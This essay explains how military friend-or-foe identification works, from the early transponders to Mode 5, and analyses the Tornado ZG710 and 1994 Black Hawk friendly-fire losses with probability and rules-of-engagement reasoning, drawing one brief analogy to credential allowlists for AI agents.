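# Why friend-or-foe authentication fails and what that implies for AI permission systems

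## How friend-or-foe identification works

Identification friend or foe, or IFF, is a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft, ship or vehicle and treats a correct coded reply as proof that the craft is friendly. A device called an interrogator sends the query, and a transponder on the craft replies. Armed forces have used such systems since the Second World War to prevent fratricide, the military term for an attack on one's own or allied forces. Fratricide still caused 24 percent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Persian Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

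Mistaken identity accounts for only part of that toll. The study reproduces a US Army tally of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, which attributes 26 percent to misidentified targets and 45 percent to poor coordination. Better identification would probably not have prevented most of those incidents. It matters most when the shooter cannot see the target, which became normal in air warfare once radar arrived.

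### From altered echoes to coded replies

A radar set sends out radio pulses and detects their echoes, which give the direction and distance of an object at night, through cloud and far beyond visual range. On an ordinary radar screen the object appears as a blob, which doesn't show the painted insignia that air forces have used since the First World War. The operator can tell that an aircraft is there, but not whose it is.

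Engineers first tried to make friendly craft reflect radar in a recognizable way. In 1937 the British ran an antenna wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and put a switch in the middle of it. Opening and closing the switch changed the wire's effective length, and so how strongly the aircraft reflected radar. The echo on the operator's screen grew and shrank in a known rhythm. This worked well for single aircraft, but the rhythms of a group would have run together, and the British never adopted the system. Two years later the US Navy mounted rods on a rotating pole atop a destroyer, which changed the ship's echo in much the same way and had the same limitation. An enemy could also have copied the rods easily.

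The British Mark I and Mark II replaced the altered echo with a transmitter. When these early transponders detected a radar pulse, they sent back a pulse on the same frequency, which made the craft show up brightly on the radar screen. This was practical while friendly radars used only two or three frequencies. By 1941 they used too many, so the Mark III moved the exchange to a separate band, 157 to 187 MHz, which made identifying a target a separate operation from detecting it. The American, British and Canadian air forces used the Mark III as their standard set during the war.

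Its successors introduced most of what is still in use. The Mark V, completed only after the war, set the two frequencies that civilian and military transponders use today. The Mark X had several kinds of question, and an improvement later let each aircraft give a distinct reply. (The X was a placeholder for a number not yet chosen, but it came to be read as a Roman ten, which is why there are no Marks VI to IX.) Adding an encrypted mode to the Mark X produced the Mark XII.

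### One Mark XII exchange

Mark XII is a protocol, an agreed format for questions and answers that many different devices can use. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, an exchange begins when a radar detects a target. The interrogator's antenna, which points the same way as the radar's, then sends a question at 1.03 GHz. In the older, unencrypted modes, the question is just two pulses, and the gap between them is its only content. A gap of 3 microseconds means Mode 1, 5 means Mode 2, and 8 means Mode 3.

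No antenna confines its signal perfectly to one direction, so a transponder off to the side might reply to an interrogation meant for another craft. To prevent this, some interrogators send an extra pulse in every direction except the one they are pointing in. A transponder does not reply if it receives the extra pulse more strongly than the interrogation.

When a transponder answers an interrogation, it replies at 1.09 GHz in all directions. The reply starts and ends with framing pulses 20.3 microseconds apart. Between them are twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 4,096 (2^12) different replies. Operators write each reply as four digits from 0 to 7. Each digit has three slots, whose pulses count for 1, 2 and 4, and the digit is the sum of the pulses sent. For the code 7654, the transponder sends all three pulses for the first digit (4 + 2 + 1), two for the second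 (4 + 2), two for the third (4 + 1) and one for the last (4). The interrogator matches the reply to the direction of the radar beam, and the code appears on the screen beside that aircraft's radar echo.

Civil aviation adopted the same frequencies and formats in the 1950s. Military Mode 3 is identical to civilian Mode A, which air traffic controllers use to tell airliners apart. In that mode, the code 7700 signals an emergency.

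| Mode | Question | Reply | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two pulses, 3 microseconds apart | Military function | No |
| 2 | Two pulses, 5 microseconds apart | Military function | No |
| 3 (civilian A) | Two pulses, 8 microseconds apart | Which aircraft it is | No |
| C (civilian) | Two pulses, 21 microseconds apart | Altitude | No |
| 4 | Four timing pulses, then up to 32 data pulses | Three pulses after one of 16 delays | Yes |

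None of the unencrypted modes proves much, because anyone with the right radio can send the question or the answer. The study distinguishes a code from a cipher. A code is a set of symbols that stands for something else, and it need not be secret. For example, anyone can find out that 20500 is the ZIP code of the White House. A cipher is useful only to people who know it. A Mode 3 reply is a code in this sense. It tells a controller which aircraft is answering, provided that the reply is truthful.

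Mode 4, on which work began in 1954, adds the cipher. The question starts with four pulses that synchronize the two devices. Up to 32 more pulses carry encrypted information that marks the question as coming from a friendly interrogator. A transponder that receives an invalid question stays silent, so an enemy cannot simply ask friendly aircraft to reveal themselves. If the question is valid, the transponder sends three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. The choice of delay carries four bits of information, against twelve in a Mode 3 reply, so it conveys very little about which aircraft is answering. It does provide evidence that the aircraft holds the current key, the secret value that both devices need for the cipher.

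The check runs in both directions, since the interrogator has to authenticate itself before the transponder will answer. Both steps depend on the key, which forces have to distribute to every unit and guard on the way. They also have to change it often, because an enemy might record a valid question and send it again. In 1993 they still did this with printed keys and mechanical settings. Some Army air defense units in Europe complained that the handling rules were so burdensome that they interfered with training on the system.

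### What Mode 5 adds, and who has it

The United States had planned a successor, the Mark XV, whose codes would have changed about once a second, but canceled it in December 1990 because of its complexity and cost. According to the trade magazine Armada International, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for a new signal format to replace Mode 4 in 1995, and NATO's members agreed to adopt the result, Mode 5, in 2002.

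DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal 2014 report by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the changes. Mode 5 encrypts questions and replies with methods that the National Security Agency has certified, uses a new waveform, and adds a random delay before each reply. Radio waves cover about 300 meters in a microsecond, so without the delay, the twelve-slot replies from two aircraft in the same beam overlap if one is less than about three kilometers farther away than the other. Random delays separate these replies so that the display can distinguish aircraft flying close together.

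The other addition, the "lethal interrogation", is meant to prevent fratricide. Just before firing, a shooter can send a final signal that a Mode 5 transponder should answer even if its crew has left it in standby and it has not replied to ordinary interrogations. The signal cannot identify a friendly craft that has no working Mode 5 transponder. In a large joint test in June 2013, DOT&E found that the Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis system both needed to improve their use of this feature.

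A question-and-answer system such as Mode 5 becomes useful only when nearly every friendly craft in an area carries it, since every craft without it looks the same as a stranger. The National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs and NATO required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by June 30, 2020, according to Defense Daily's *Raytheon Preparing Military Aircraft for IFF Mode 5 Mandate by Next June* (2019). Britain spent £260 million fitting Mode 5 to more than 400 aircraft, ships, vehicles and radars of 31 types. Without it, British forces could not have joined coalition operations overseas, according to *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire*, an announcement by DE&S, the defence ministry's procurement arm.

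Other allies are still adding Mode 5 years after the deadline. A Canadian project that includes Mode 5 transponders for the air force is scheduled to make its first delivery in fiscal year 2025/26 and its final delivery in 2029/30, according to the Department of National Defence's *Multi-Fleet Air Traffic Management Avionics*. Janes (2026) reported that Portugal awarded a contract in December 2025 to add Mode 5 to five more of its maritime patrol aircraft. The US Navy seems to have moved on to upkeep. Its budget line for fitting the system to aircraft fell from $49 million in 2018 to a request of $3 million for 2026, and much of that request is for replacing obsolete parts and meeting new cryptographic requirements, according to HigherGov's *ID Systems*.

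NATO policy calls for an IFF device to be checked independently, first by itself and again once it is part of an aircraft or ship, according to a document of the Italian Ministry of Defence (2025). D'Urso (2026) reported in *BAE Systems' New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* that a new combined interrogator and transponder for the F-16 fighter had passed only the device-level tests by October 2026, with those on the aircraft still to come. Device-level tests do not show whether the whole aircraft will answer correctly or whether its crew will see the answers of others.

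### Friends and unknowns

All of these systems use cooperative identification, which requires the target to do something, such as reply or display a sign. Painted insignia and reflectors that a crew adds to strengthen its radar echo are also cooperative. Noncooperative identification relies on what the observer can measure without the target's help, such as shape, speed or radar echo.

Cooperative systems can identify friends but not enemies. The Office of Technology Assessment says they "are really just friend identifiers". If the keys are secure, a correct Mode 4 or Mode 5 reply is positive evidence that a craft is a friend. A missing reply could mean that the craft is an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder, or a neutral aircraft that never had a key, such as an airliner, which can answer in Mode A but not in a military cipher. The interrogator's crew can therefore sort targets only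 into friends and unknowns, which are targets that nothing has yet shown to be either friend or enemy.

Finding the enemies among unknown aircraft takes evidence that doesn't depend on their cooperation. One technique identifies the type of jet engine from the way its spinning blades slightly shift the frequency of a radar echo. This can distinguish a fighter from a transport, because the two use very different engines. It cannot always distinguish a military transport from a civilian one, since the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport can use the same engine. A radar with much shorter pulses could pick out individual surfaces of an aircraft, but its users would need a catalog of how every likely aircraft looks on radar from every angle.

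Knowing the type of a tank or aircraft may not show which side it is on either. During the Cold War, a Soviet-made tank in Europe belonged to the other side, but in the Gulf War, Syrian allies drove the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France. The US armed services agreed that they would have to combine several measurements to identify an enemy. One practical advantage of noncooperative methods over IFF is that they bring some benefit as soon as a few units have them.

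Neither method determines whether anyone should shoot. In computer security, authentication means checking who a party is, and authorization means deciding what that party may do or what others may do to it. An IFF exchange performs only authentication. Authorization comes from the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force may fire and what it should assume about an unknown. Two ships with identical interrogators can get no reply from the same aircraft and act differently because their orders differ. "The IFF failed" may therefore mean that the exchange gave a wrong or missing answer, or that someone drew the wrong conclusion from a correct one. A better cipher can help only with the first kind of failure.

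The same distinction applies to an AI agent, an AI system that acts through software tools or machines with little or no human approval of each step. Such an agent might delete files, send payments or steer a drone. Its designers can use credentials to decide what it may do and to whom. A credential is something a party presents to prove its identity or status, such as a coded reply, a key or a token. Designers can also use an allowlist, which is a list of approved entries. A permission allowlist contains the actions the agent may take, and software around the agent can block the rest. A protection allowlist contains the people, groups or facilities the agent must not harm. IFF resembles a protection allowlist whose entries are the holders of the current key. But a protected party may have no key and may never have heard of the list. Could a list of credentials still reliably keep an AI agent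 from harming the parties it is supposed to spare?

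## What a missing reply proves, and what to do about an unknown

On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the Iraq War, a US Army crew operating a Patriot surface-to-air missile battery in Kuwait interrogated an approaching target and got no reply. The crew mistook the target, a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, for an enemy missile and shot it down.

### The loss of Tornado ZG710

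The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force's inquiry, the aircraft had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile struck. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The crew of ZG710 had no reason to think that their IFF had failed. Before the engines were started, the ground crew had tested the encrypted Mode 4 and found it working. A Rapier missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no fault. On the way back, the navigator checked the switches and found them in the right positions. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that ZG710 had answered any interrogation during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator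 had not turned the system off, by accident or deliberately.

The most likely cause was a power supply failure. Investigators discovered that some power failures in the Tornado's IFF might not trigger a cockpit warning. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but a crew could follow them only if it knew its IFF had failed. The inquiry also judged the instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

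The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on its screen, marked as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, and heading straight for the battery. The Patriot system recognized such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended toward its base. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

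The crew had about one minute to decide. It interrogated the target, got no reply and fired in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the crew's training had stressed reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, and had not focused on recognizing false alarms.

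Mode 4 was the battery's only means of recognizing a friend. It should also have been able to use the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. According to McCarthy's (2013) Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a data link to headquarters would normally have supplied the codes. Without one, the crew had to get them from another source and enter them by hand. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other radars could have provided, and the voice relay was too slow for it to ask about a target one minute away.

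The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributing factor, but how much they would have helped depends on what had gone wrong in the Tornado. Two modes that share a power supply are not independent checks, so a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would have disabled Mode 1 too. Access to the wider air picture could have helped whatever the fault was. The inquiry thought it would have made the crew more likely to identify ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working.

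Other units had chances to notice the missing reply earlier. The Rapier unit logged no fault, but that does not show that anyone had interrogated the aircraft and received an answer. McCarthy suggests that the unit may have failed to interrogate ZG710, failed to note the missing reply, or had a faulty IFF of its own. Air traffic controllers also commonly interrogate aircraft that enter their airspace, and McCarthy recommends finding out why nobody reported that ZG710 was not answering.

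The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who ran operations. The head of RAF Strike Command added two measures to alert crews to a failed transponder while they could still respond. He recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after takeoff, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every kind of IFF failure. McCarthy proposes repeating the exchange whenever a new controller takes over the aircraft, and having someone independent verify the codes. A ground crew that tests a transponder with the codes it has just loaded can confirm that the device works, but can't tell whether the codes are correct.

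### How likely a silent target is to be an enemy

Even if friends seldom fail to reply, a missing reply alone doesn't show that a target is probably an enemy, because that probability also depends on how many friends and enemies there are. Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how evidence should change a belief, takes these numbers into account.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) in 30 days of fighting in Iraq. It also reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. By a rough calculation, friendly flights outnumbered these missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

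Suppose that each sortie and each missile produces one track on a radar screen, that no enemy ever gives a valid reply, and that a fraction *f* of friends fail to reply. The silent tracks then consist of 9 enemies and 41,000 × *f* friends, so the chance that a silent track is an enemy is:

P(enemy, given no reply) = 9 / (9 + 41,000 × *f*)

If 2 percent of friends fail to reply, 820 friendly tracks are silent along with the 9 missiles, and the chance that a given silent track is an enemy is about 1 percent. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, 41 friends are silent and the chance is 18 percent. At 0.01 percent, about 4 are silent and the chance is 69 percent. A silent track is more likely to be an enemy than a friend only if fewer than about one friend in 4,600 fails to reply. For 99 percent confidence that it is an enemy, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 450,000.

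These failure rates are illustrative. The published summary of the Defense Science Board's findings gives no actual rate, but it says that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board's task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a thorough fix. Mode 4's poor record makes the most favorable of the three rates hard to believe.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of enemies to friends. If there were as many enemies as friends, a 2 percent failure rate would make a silent target 98 percent likely to be an enemy. Ten years before the Tornado was lost, the Office of Technology Assessment wrote that when the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is likely to be friendly. It concluded that a failure to answer probably does not justify firing.

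Counting one track per sortie is a simplification. The Defense Science Board noted that with about 60 Patriot units in the region, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could lead to fratricide. An aircraft may pass several batteries during a flight of some hours, while a short-range ballistic missile is in the air for minutes, so counting every observation would probably make a silent track even less likely to be an enemy. But some sorties never came within range of a Patriot, and leaving them out would make a silent track more likely to be an enemy. The nine enemies were also all ballistic missiles, whereas the crew that shot down ZG710 believed it was facing an anti-radiation missile, and the board's summary mentions no attack by one.

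Interrogating an aircraft again does not necessarily help. A transponder without power will not answer a second interrogation, whether it comes from the same air-defense battery or another one. Repeated interrogation can rule out a momentary fault, such as overlapping signals, but it adds almost nothing when the cause is permanent. Evidence that does not depend on the transponder does much more to change the odds that the aircraft is hostile.

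Flight profile can provide such evidence. Suppose every enemy missile fits the profile the system looks for, some share of friendly aircraft also fits it, and whether a friendly aircraft fits doesn't depend on whether its transponder works. We then multiply the number of silent friends in the formula by that share. The table gives the chance that a silent target that fits the profile is an enemy.

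| Friends that fit the profile | 2% fail to reply | 0.1% fail to reply | 0.01% fail to reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (the profile adds nothing) | 1% | 18% | 69% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 52% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

Even with an unreliable transponder, a silent target that fits the profile is very probably an enemy if only one friend in a thousand fits it, but very probably a friend if one in ten does. These shares are also illustrative, but they show why the breadth of the Patriot's missile criteria mattered so much.

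The share has to be calculated from the aircraft that the battery sees. ZG710 was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base. McCarthy describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the aircraft stays high until shortly before the approach and then dives rapidly toward the runway. Other aircraft following the same procedure would have looked much the same to the battery. A profile might be rare among all 41,000 sorties but common on the approach to one air base, where it would be weak evidence that a target was hostile.

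The Patriot's classification also depended partly on the transponder, because the lack of an IFF reply was one of its criteria. A crew that treated the missile symbol and the missing reply as two separate pieces of evidence would have counted the missing reply twice.

### Choosing which error to risk

Even when a crew can estimate the probability that an aircraft is hostile, it needs a default rule for whether to fire when no credential identifies the aircraft. The crew can mistake a friend or neutral for an enemy and shoot it down, or mistake an enemy for a friend or neutral and let it through. A rule that makes one error rarer usually makes the other more common, so the choice of rule depends on how much harm each error would do.

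Let *p* be the chance that the target is an enemy. Firing does harm if the target is a friend, which has a chance of 1 − *p*. Holding fire does harm if it is an enemy. On average, firing does less harm only if:

harm from a missed enemy / harm from shooting a friend > (1 − *p*) / *p*

With the Iraq figures and a 2 percent failure rate, the right-hand side is 820 / 9, or about 91. Firing at a silent target on no other evidence would make sense only if a missed enemy did more than about 91 times as much harm as the loss of a friendly aircraft. That threshold falls to about 4.6 times as much harm at a failure rate of 0.1 percent, and to about half as much at 0.01 percent.

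The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts two defenses that make this choice in opposite ways. The first is the defense of an aircraft carrier, a single target of enormous value with many aircraft and their crews aboard. Even one attacker that gets through can put the carrier out of action for a long time. During hostilities, the Navy's defenders therefore assume that an approaching aircraft is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly, or at least not threatening.

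The other is the defense of a large area, such as NATO's plan for a war in Europe. NATO would have attacked enemy airfields first and then met the remaining aircraft with a screen of fighters. The next layers might have been a belt of surface-to-air missiles, more fighters to catch whatever got past, and finally short-range weapons around the most valuable sites. The sky would have been full of friendly aircraft heading in many directions. An enemy that slipped past one layer would have met the next. Most targets were also spread out, so a hit on one would have mattered less than a hit on a carrier. Area defenders therefore assume that an unknown may be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is hostile.

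Shooting down a friend is equally bad whether the defenders are protecting a carrier or a large area, but a missed enemy does much more harm to a carrier. This difference determines both the rules for unknown aircraft and the technology each defense needs. Carrier defenders assume that an unknown is an enemy, and a returning Navy pilot has to convince them otherwise, so the Navy wants a friend identifier that never fails. Fighter pilots defending a large area already assume that an unknown may be a friend, so they gain little from a cooperative system and instead need a way to recognize enemies.

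Carrier forces sometimes shoot down their own aircraft by mistake. The USS *Gettysburg*, operating with the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18 fighters. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

Soldiers on the ground often follow something close to the carrier rule, because each crew is defending itself. Evidence from the Second World War, training exercises and tests shows that the tank that shoots first has a substantial advantage. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a shooter who feels safe will wait until it is nearly certain that a target is hostile, while one who feels in immediate danger may need to be highly confident that the target is *not* hostile before holding fire. The Patriot crew in Kuwait felt in immediate danger because it believed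 a missile was about to hit its own battery, and its self-defense rules allowed it to treat an unknown much as a carrier's escorts would. But the sky was full of friendly aircraft, so an area defender's assumption would have been right far more often.

Fear can also distort people's estimates of how likely an enemy is. In air defense exercises, units were much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if "hostile" aircraft had just attacked them, though no one had taught them to do this. Crews with the shortest-range weapons made the most identification errors because they could not engage a jet until it was very close. Targets are harder to recognize at longer range, but crews can also have more time to decide.

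A crew with time can look for more evidence before deciding whether to fire. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti pilot was suspected of shooting down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all ejected safely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* quotes a former pilot who said that someone who gets no friendly reply from beyond visual range should then identify the aircraft by eye. It was unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on, but the former pilot thought it would be hard to mistake one for an Iranian aircraft.

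Fighter pilots can still make such mistakes about their own side. According to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, the US military said an American F-16 pilot ejected on December 4, 2026, "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". This wording leaves open whether a missing reply played a part. Unlike a fighter pilot, a Patriot crew cannot fly up to a target and look at it.

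The extra evidence also has to be able to change the shooter's mind. At the Battle of Empress Augusta Bay in the Second World War, the commander of the American cruiser *Montpelier* had orders to fire at a ship he could not identify. He deliberately missed with the first salvo, then listened to the radio for two minutes in case anyone complained. Nobody did, so he fired to hit. The target was the American destroyer *Spence*, whose crew radioed for a ceasefire before the shells did any damage. The commander had given a friendly ship the chance to object, but he then treated silence as if it identified an enemy.

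Delaying action to identify an unknown contact also has risks. In August 1942, the American destroyer *Blue* and the Japanese destroyer *Kawakaze* detected each other in the dark at almost the same moment. The *Kawakaze* was an unidentified blob on the *Blue*'s radar, so the *Blue* crept forward for a better look. The Japanese lookouts, who had oversized night binoculars, had already identified their target. The *Kawakaze*'s torpedoes tore off the *Blue*'s stern, and the Americans later scuttled the ship.

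The Office of Technology Assessment uses this trade-off to argue against trying to eliminate fratricide. As rules become stricter, a force loses fewer people to its own fire but more to the enemy's, because it hesitates or passes up good shots. Total losses fall at first and then rise. For the same reason, an infantry officer who had served in Vietnam said he would accept casualties of up to 5 percent from his own side's artillery during an assault. If the enemy inflicted another 5 percent, the total would still be lower than the 15 percent the enemy might inflict if the artillery stopped too soon.

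The argument shows that there is a best level of strictness, but not what it is. The same study found that many of the fratricides in the 1991 Gulf War occurred when the shooter was in no immediate danger and could have taken more time. American forces could see and shoot farther than the Iraqis, so stricter rules might have reduced their total losses. But according to the study, American units might have failed to surround the Iraqi army if they had fought each battle more slowly. In the calculation above, air superiority lowers the chance that an unknown is an enemy and usually reduces the harm a missed enemy can do, and both changes favor holding fire.

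### Restrictions that do not depend on identification

Forces can also prevent some mistakes by controlling where friends may go and where weapons may fire. Commanders in the First World War divided the battlefield into "no-fire" and "free-fire" zones because pilots could barely tell whose infantry was below them. In the Second World War, the Germans drew safety lines to keep their aircraft from attacking German troops. The lines worked well at first in the West, but attacks on friendly units increased sharply once the army was advancing quickly through France. Pilots could still recognize tanks as well as before, but they had relied on the lines for much of the identification, and the lines were no longer in the right place.

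The Office of Technology Assessment describes the equivalent for air defense. Surface-to-air missiles guard strips of airspace called missile engagement zones. Friendly aircraft must stay out of them, so the missile crews can treat anything inside as hostile. Fighters patrol separate fighter engagement zones, where the missiles do not routinely fire. Friendly aircraft can cross the missile zones through undefended corridors.

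A corridor can protect a friendly aircraft whose transponder is dead, because radar can locate the aircraft without a reply. But an enemy can also enter through a corridor, and can soon find it by tracking friendly aircraft, so commanders have to move corridors often and tell every pilot and battery about each change. This is difficult even for a well-equipped force. In the 1991 war, Air Force and Navy radios were not always compatible, and the daily orders for air operations were so long that they took considerable time to send. In 2003, the Patriot battery in Kuwait had trouble getting even its Mode 1 codes.

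Investigators nevertheless proposed corridors as one remedy after the 2003 losses. The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors and a repair of Mode 4. The Ministry of Defence observed that ZG710 might have taken a different route if the planners of the approach to Ali Al Salem had considered the Patriot batteries' positions and missile range. McCarthy adds that every weapon system in the region should be able to display such corridors and comply with them. He also proposes that crews be able to stop an engagement after launching a missile at a friend, as a safeguard for when everything else has failed.

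The Patriot's long range made separate zones less practical. In Europe it could reach almost everywhere that fighters would operate, so strictly dividing the airspace would have wasted much of that range. The Army and the Air Force therefore began to test joint engagement zones, in which missiles and fighters would work in the same airspace. Joint zones make better use of both, but they require missile crews to know which aircraft are friendly, a problem that separate zones avoid. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that in a large battle the networks carrying this information to Patriot batteries could become saturated.

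In the 1991 war, commanders used a simpler restriction, a permanent weapons hold that let Patriot batteries fire at Iraqi Scud missiles but not at aircraft. Friendly pilots strayed into the Army's air defense areas many times, and no ground unit shot any of them down. If the crews had treated everything in those areas as hostile, these navigation errors could have been fatal.

As a result, the Patriot played essentially no part in defending against aircraft. The coalition could accept this because it had command of the air, and its fighters could deal with whatever aircraft Iraq sent up. A force facing a strong enemy air force would lose much more protection by not firing its longest-range ground-based defenses.

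The 2003 deployment had a similar restriction in practice. According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriots had no assigned air defense role in that war. Their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They still shot down two coalition aircraft and killed three crew members. The system had classified one of the aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, as a ballistic missile. Both Patriot crews fired at what their screens showed as missiles, so even a complete ban on firing at aircraft would have allowed them to fire.

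## Valid credentials that the checker did not read

Tornado ZG710 probably never answered the Patriot battery. In other cases the friend does answer, or shows the agreed sign, and the shooter still doesn't find out. The interrogator may miss the reply, or the display may not show it. Sometimes one person sees it and never tells the person with the weapon. To the shooter, all of these look the same as a target that never identified itself. A more reliable transponder or a stronger cipher would not help, because the friend's credential is already valid.

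### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters both belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Iraq's Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracked and controlled the operation's flights, was orbiting over Turkey, just north of the zone.

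*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the Air Force's investigation by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, gives the most careful account of the electronic evidence. The helicopters could answer in Modes 1, 2 and 4. Mode 1 offered 32 codes, and the operation used two of them, one inside the no-fly zone and one outside. The F-15s had switched to the inside code, but the helicopters kept using the outside code after they entered the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots said that they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

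The president of the Air Force's investigation board said the wrong code caused the lack of a Mode 1 response, but GAO found that this was a mistake. A Mode 1 interrogation is only a pair of pulses, and a transponder answers it with whatever code its crew has set, so a transponder with the wrong code should still reply. Whether the pilot sees that reply depends on the interrogator's settings. An Air Force task force reviewed the settings that the lead F-15 pilot had described in testimony and found that, on two of the attempts, the display should have shown any Mode 1 or Mode 2 response, whatever the code.

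The helicopters' Mode 2 code was correct for that day. The operation's rules made Modes 2 and 4 the main ways to recognize friendly aircraft inside the zone, but the lead pilot's preflight briefing had specified Modes 1 and 4. The fighters therefore planned to rely on Mode 1, the only code the helicopters had wrong, and not to use Mode 2.

On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot reported a positive Mode 4 response to the first interrogation. Nine days later, the pilot testified that the response had lasted only a second and attributed it to an equipment anomaly. Leveson, Allen and Storey write in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the remaining four or five seconds of that interrogation were negative, as was a second check.

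One second of a correct reply should have outweighed several seconds of silence, because an enemy without the current key should almost never give one. Mixed results therefore suggest a friend with a poor connection, unless the interrogator is prone to false positives. The lead pilot instead trusted the silence and dismissed the brief reply as an error.

Tests did not settle what had happened. Pilots who flew the same two F-15s just before and after the shootdown had no trouble with their IFF. The lead aircraft's interrogator passed its tests. The wingman's could not display Mode 4 replies from a test set, though a later laboratory examination found nothing that would have affected its performance. One helicopter's transponder was beyond testing. The other had been switched on, but the laboratory could not tell whether it had been fully working. Neither the Air Force nor GAO could explain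 the silence. (Leveson and colleagues apply the task force's finding about wrong codes to Mode 4, but GAO's text applies it only to Modes 1 and 2.)

The AWACS, meanwhile, was receiving the helicopters' Mode 1 and Mode 2 replies. They were intermittent from about seven minutes before the shootdown, became more frequent for three minutes, and were then continuous for two. In the last two minutes, the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the AWACS screens for the crew to tell the helicopters apart from the fighters. The replies show that a transponder was answering in at least those two modes while the F-15s displayed nothing.

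The AWACS crew also knew about the flight from the helicopters' own radio calls. The fighter pilots did not know that any friendly helicopter was in the zone, and they twice reported unknown radar contacts to the AWACS crew. According to Leveson and colleagues, the crew first answered that they had no radar contact at that spot. The second time, a controller confirmed a contact but didn't mention that it might be friendly. The display may have contributed. When the helicopters' radar returns faded in mountainous terrain, the AWACS computer kept moving their track at its last known speed and heading but dropped the H that had marked it as a helicopter.

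The helicopter crews could not correct the mistake because they were on a different radio frequency and did not hear it. Even on the same frequency, they could have talked to the F-15s only if the fighters had turned off the anti-jamming feature on their newer radios. The fighters' instructions listed the types of aircraft that required this, but left out the Black Hawk. The operation's commander later testified that staff had described the separate frequency as a safety measure, since the helicopters' radios lacked the anti-jamming feature. Helicopter pilots testified that, six months before the incident, they had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters.

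Two planning documents had also misled the fighter pilots. The operation's rules required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception for their frequent trips to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The daily flight order gave no specific flying times for the helicopters, only the words "as required".

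With no electronic answer, the pilots tried to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and the wingman for two or three. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-designed helicopters that Iraq flew. The Black Hawks carried wing-mounted fuel tanks, which none of the Black Hawk pictures in the pilots' training showed. The wingman radioed "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirming his identification.

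The pilots had time to resolve the contradiction. The rules required them to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS who could stop an engagement, but the F-15 pilots did not. The officer knew about the intercept but did not expect the pilots to fire so quickly. An official responsible for the day's flights told GAO the helicopters were so slow that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refueled and still caught them before they left the zone. Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders began listing helicopter flight times on the daily order.

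### The jets that the USS Gettysburg took for missiles

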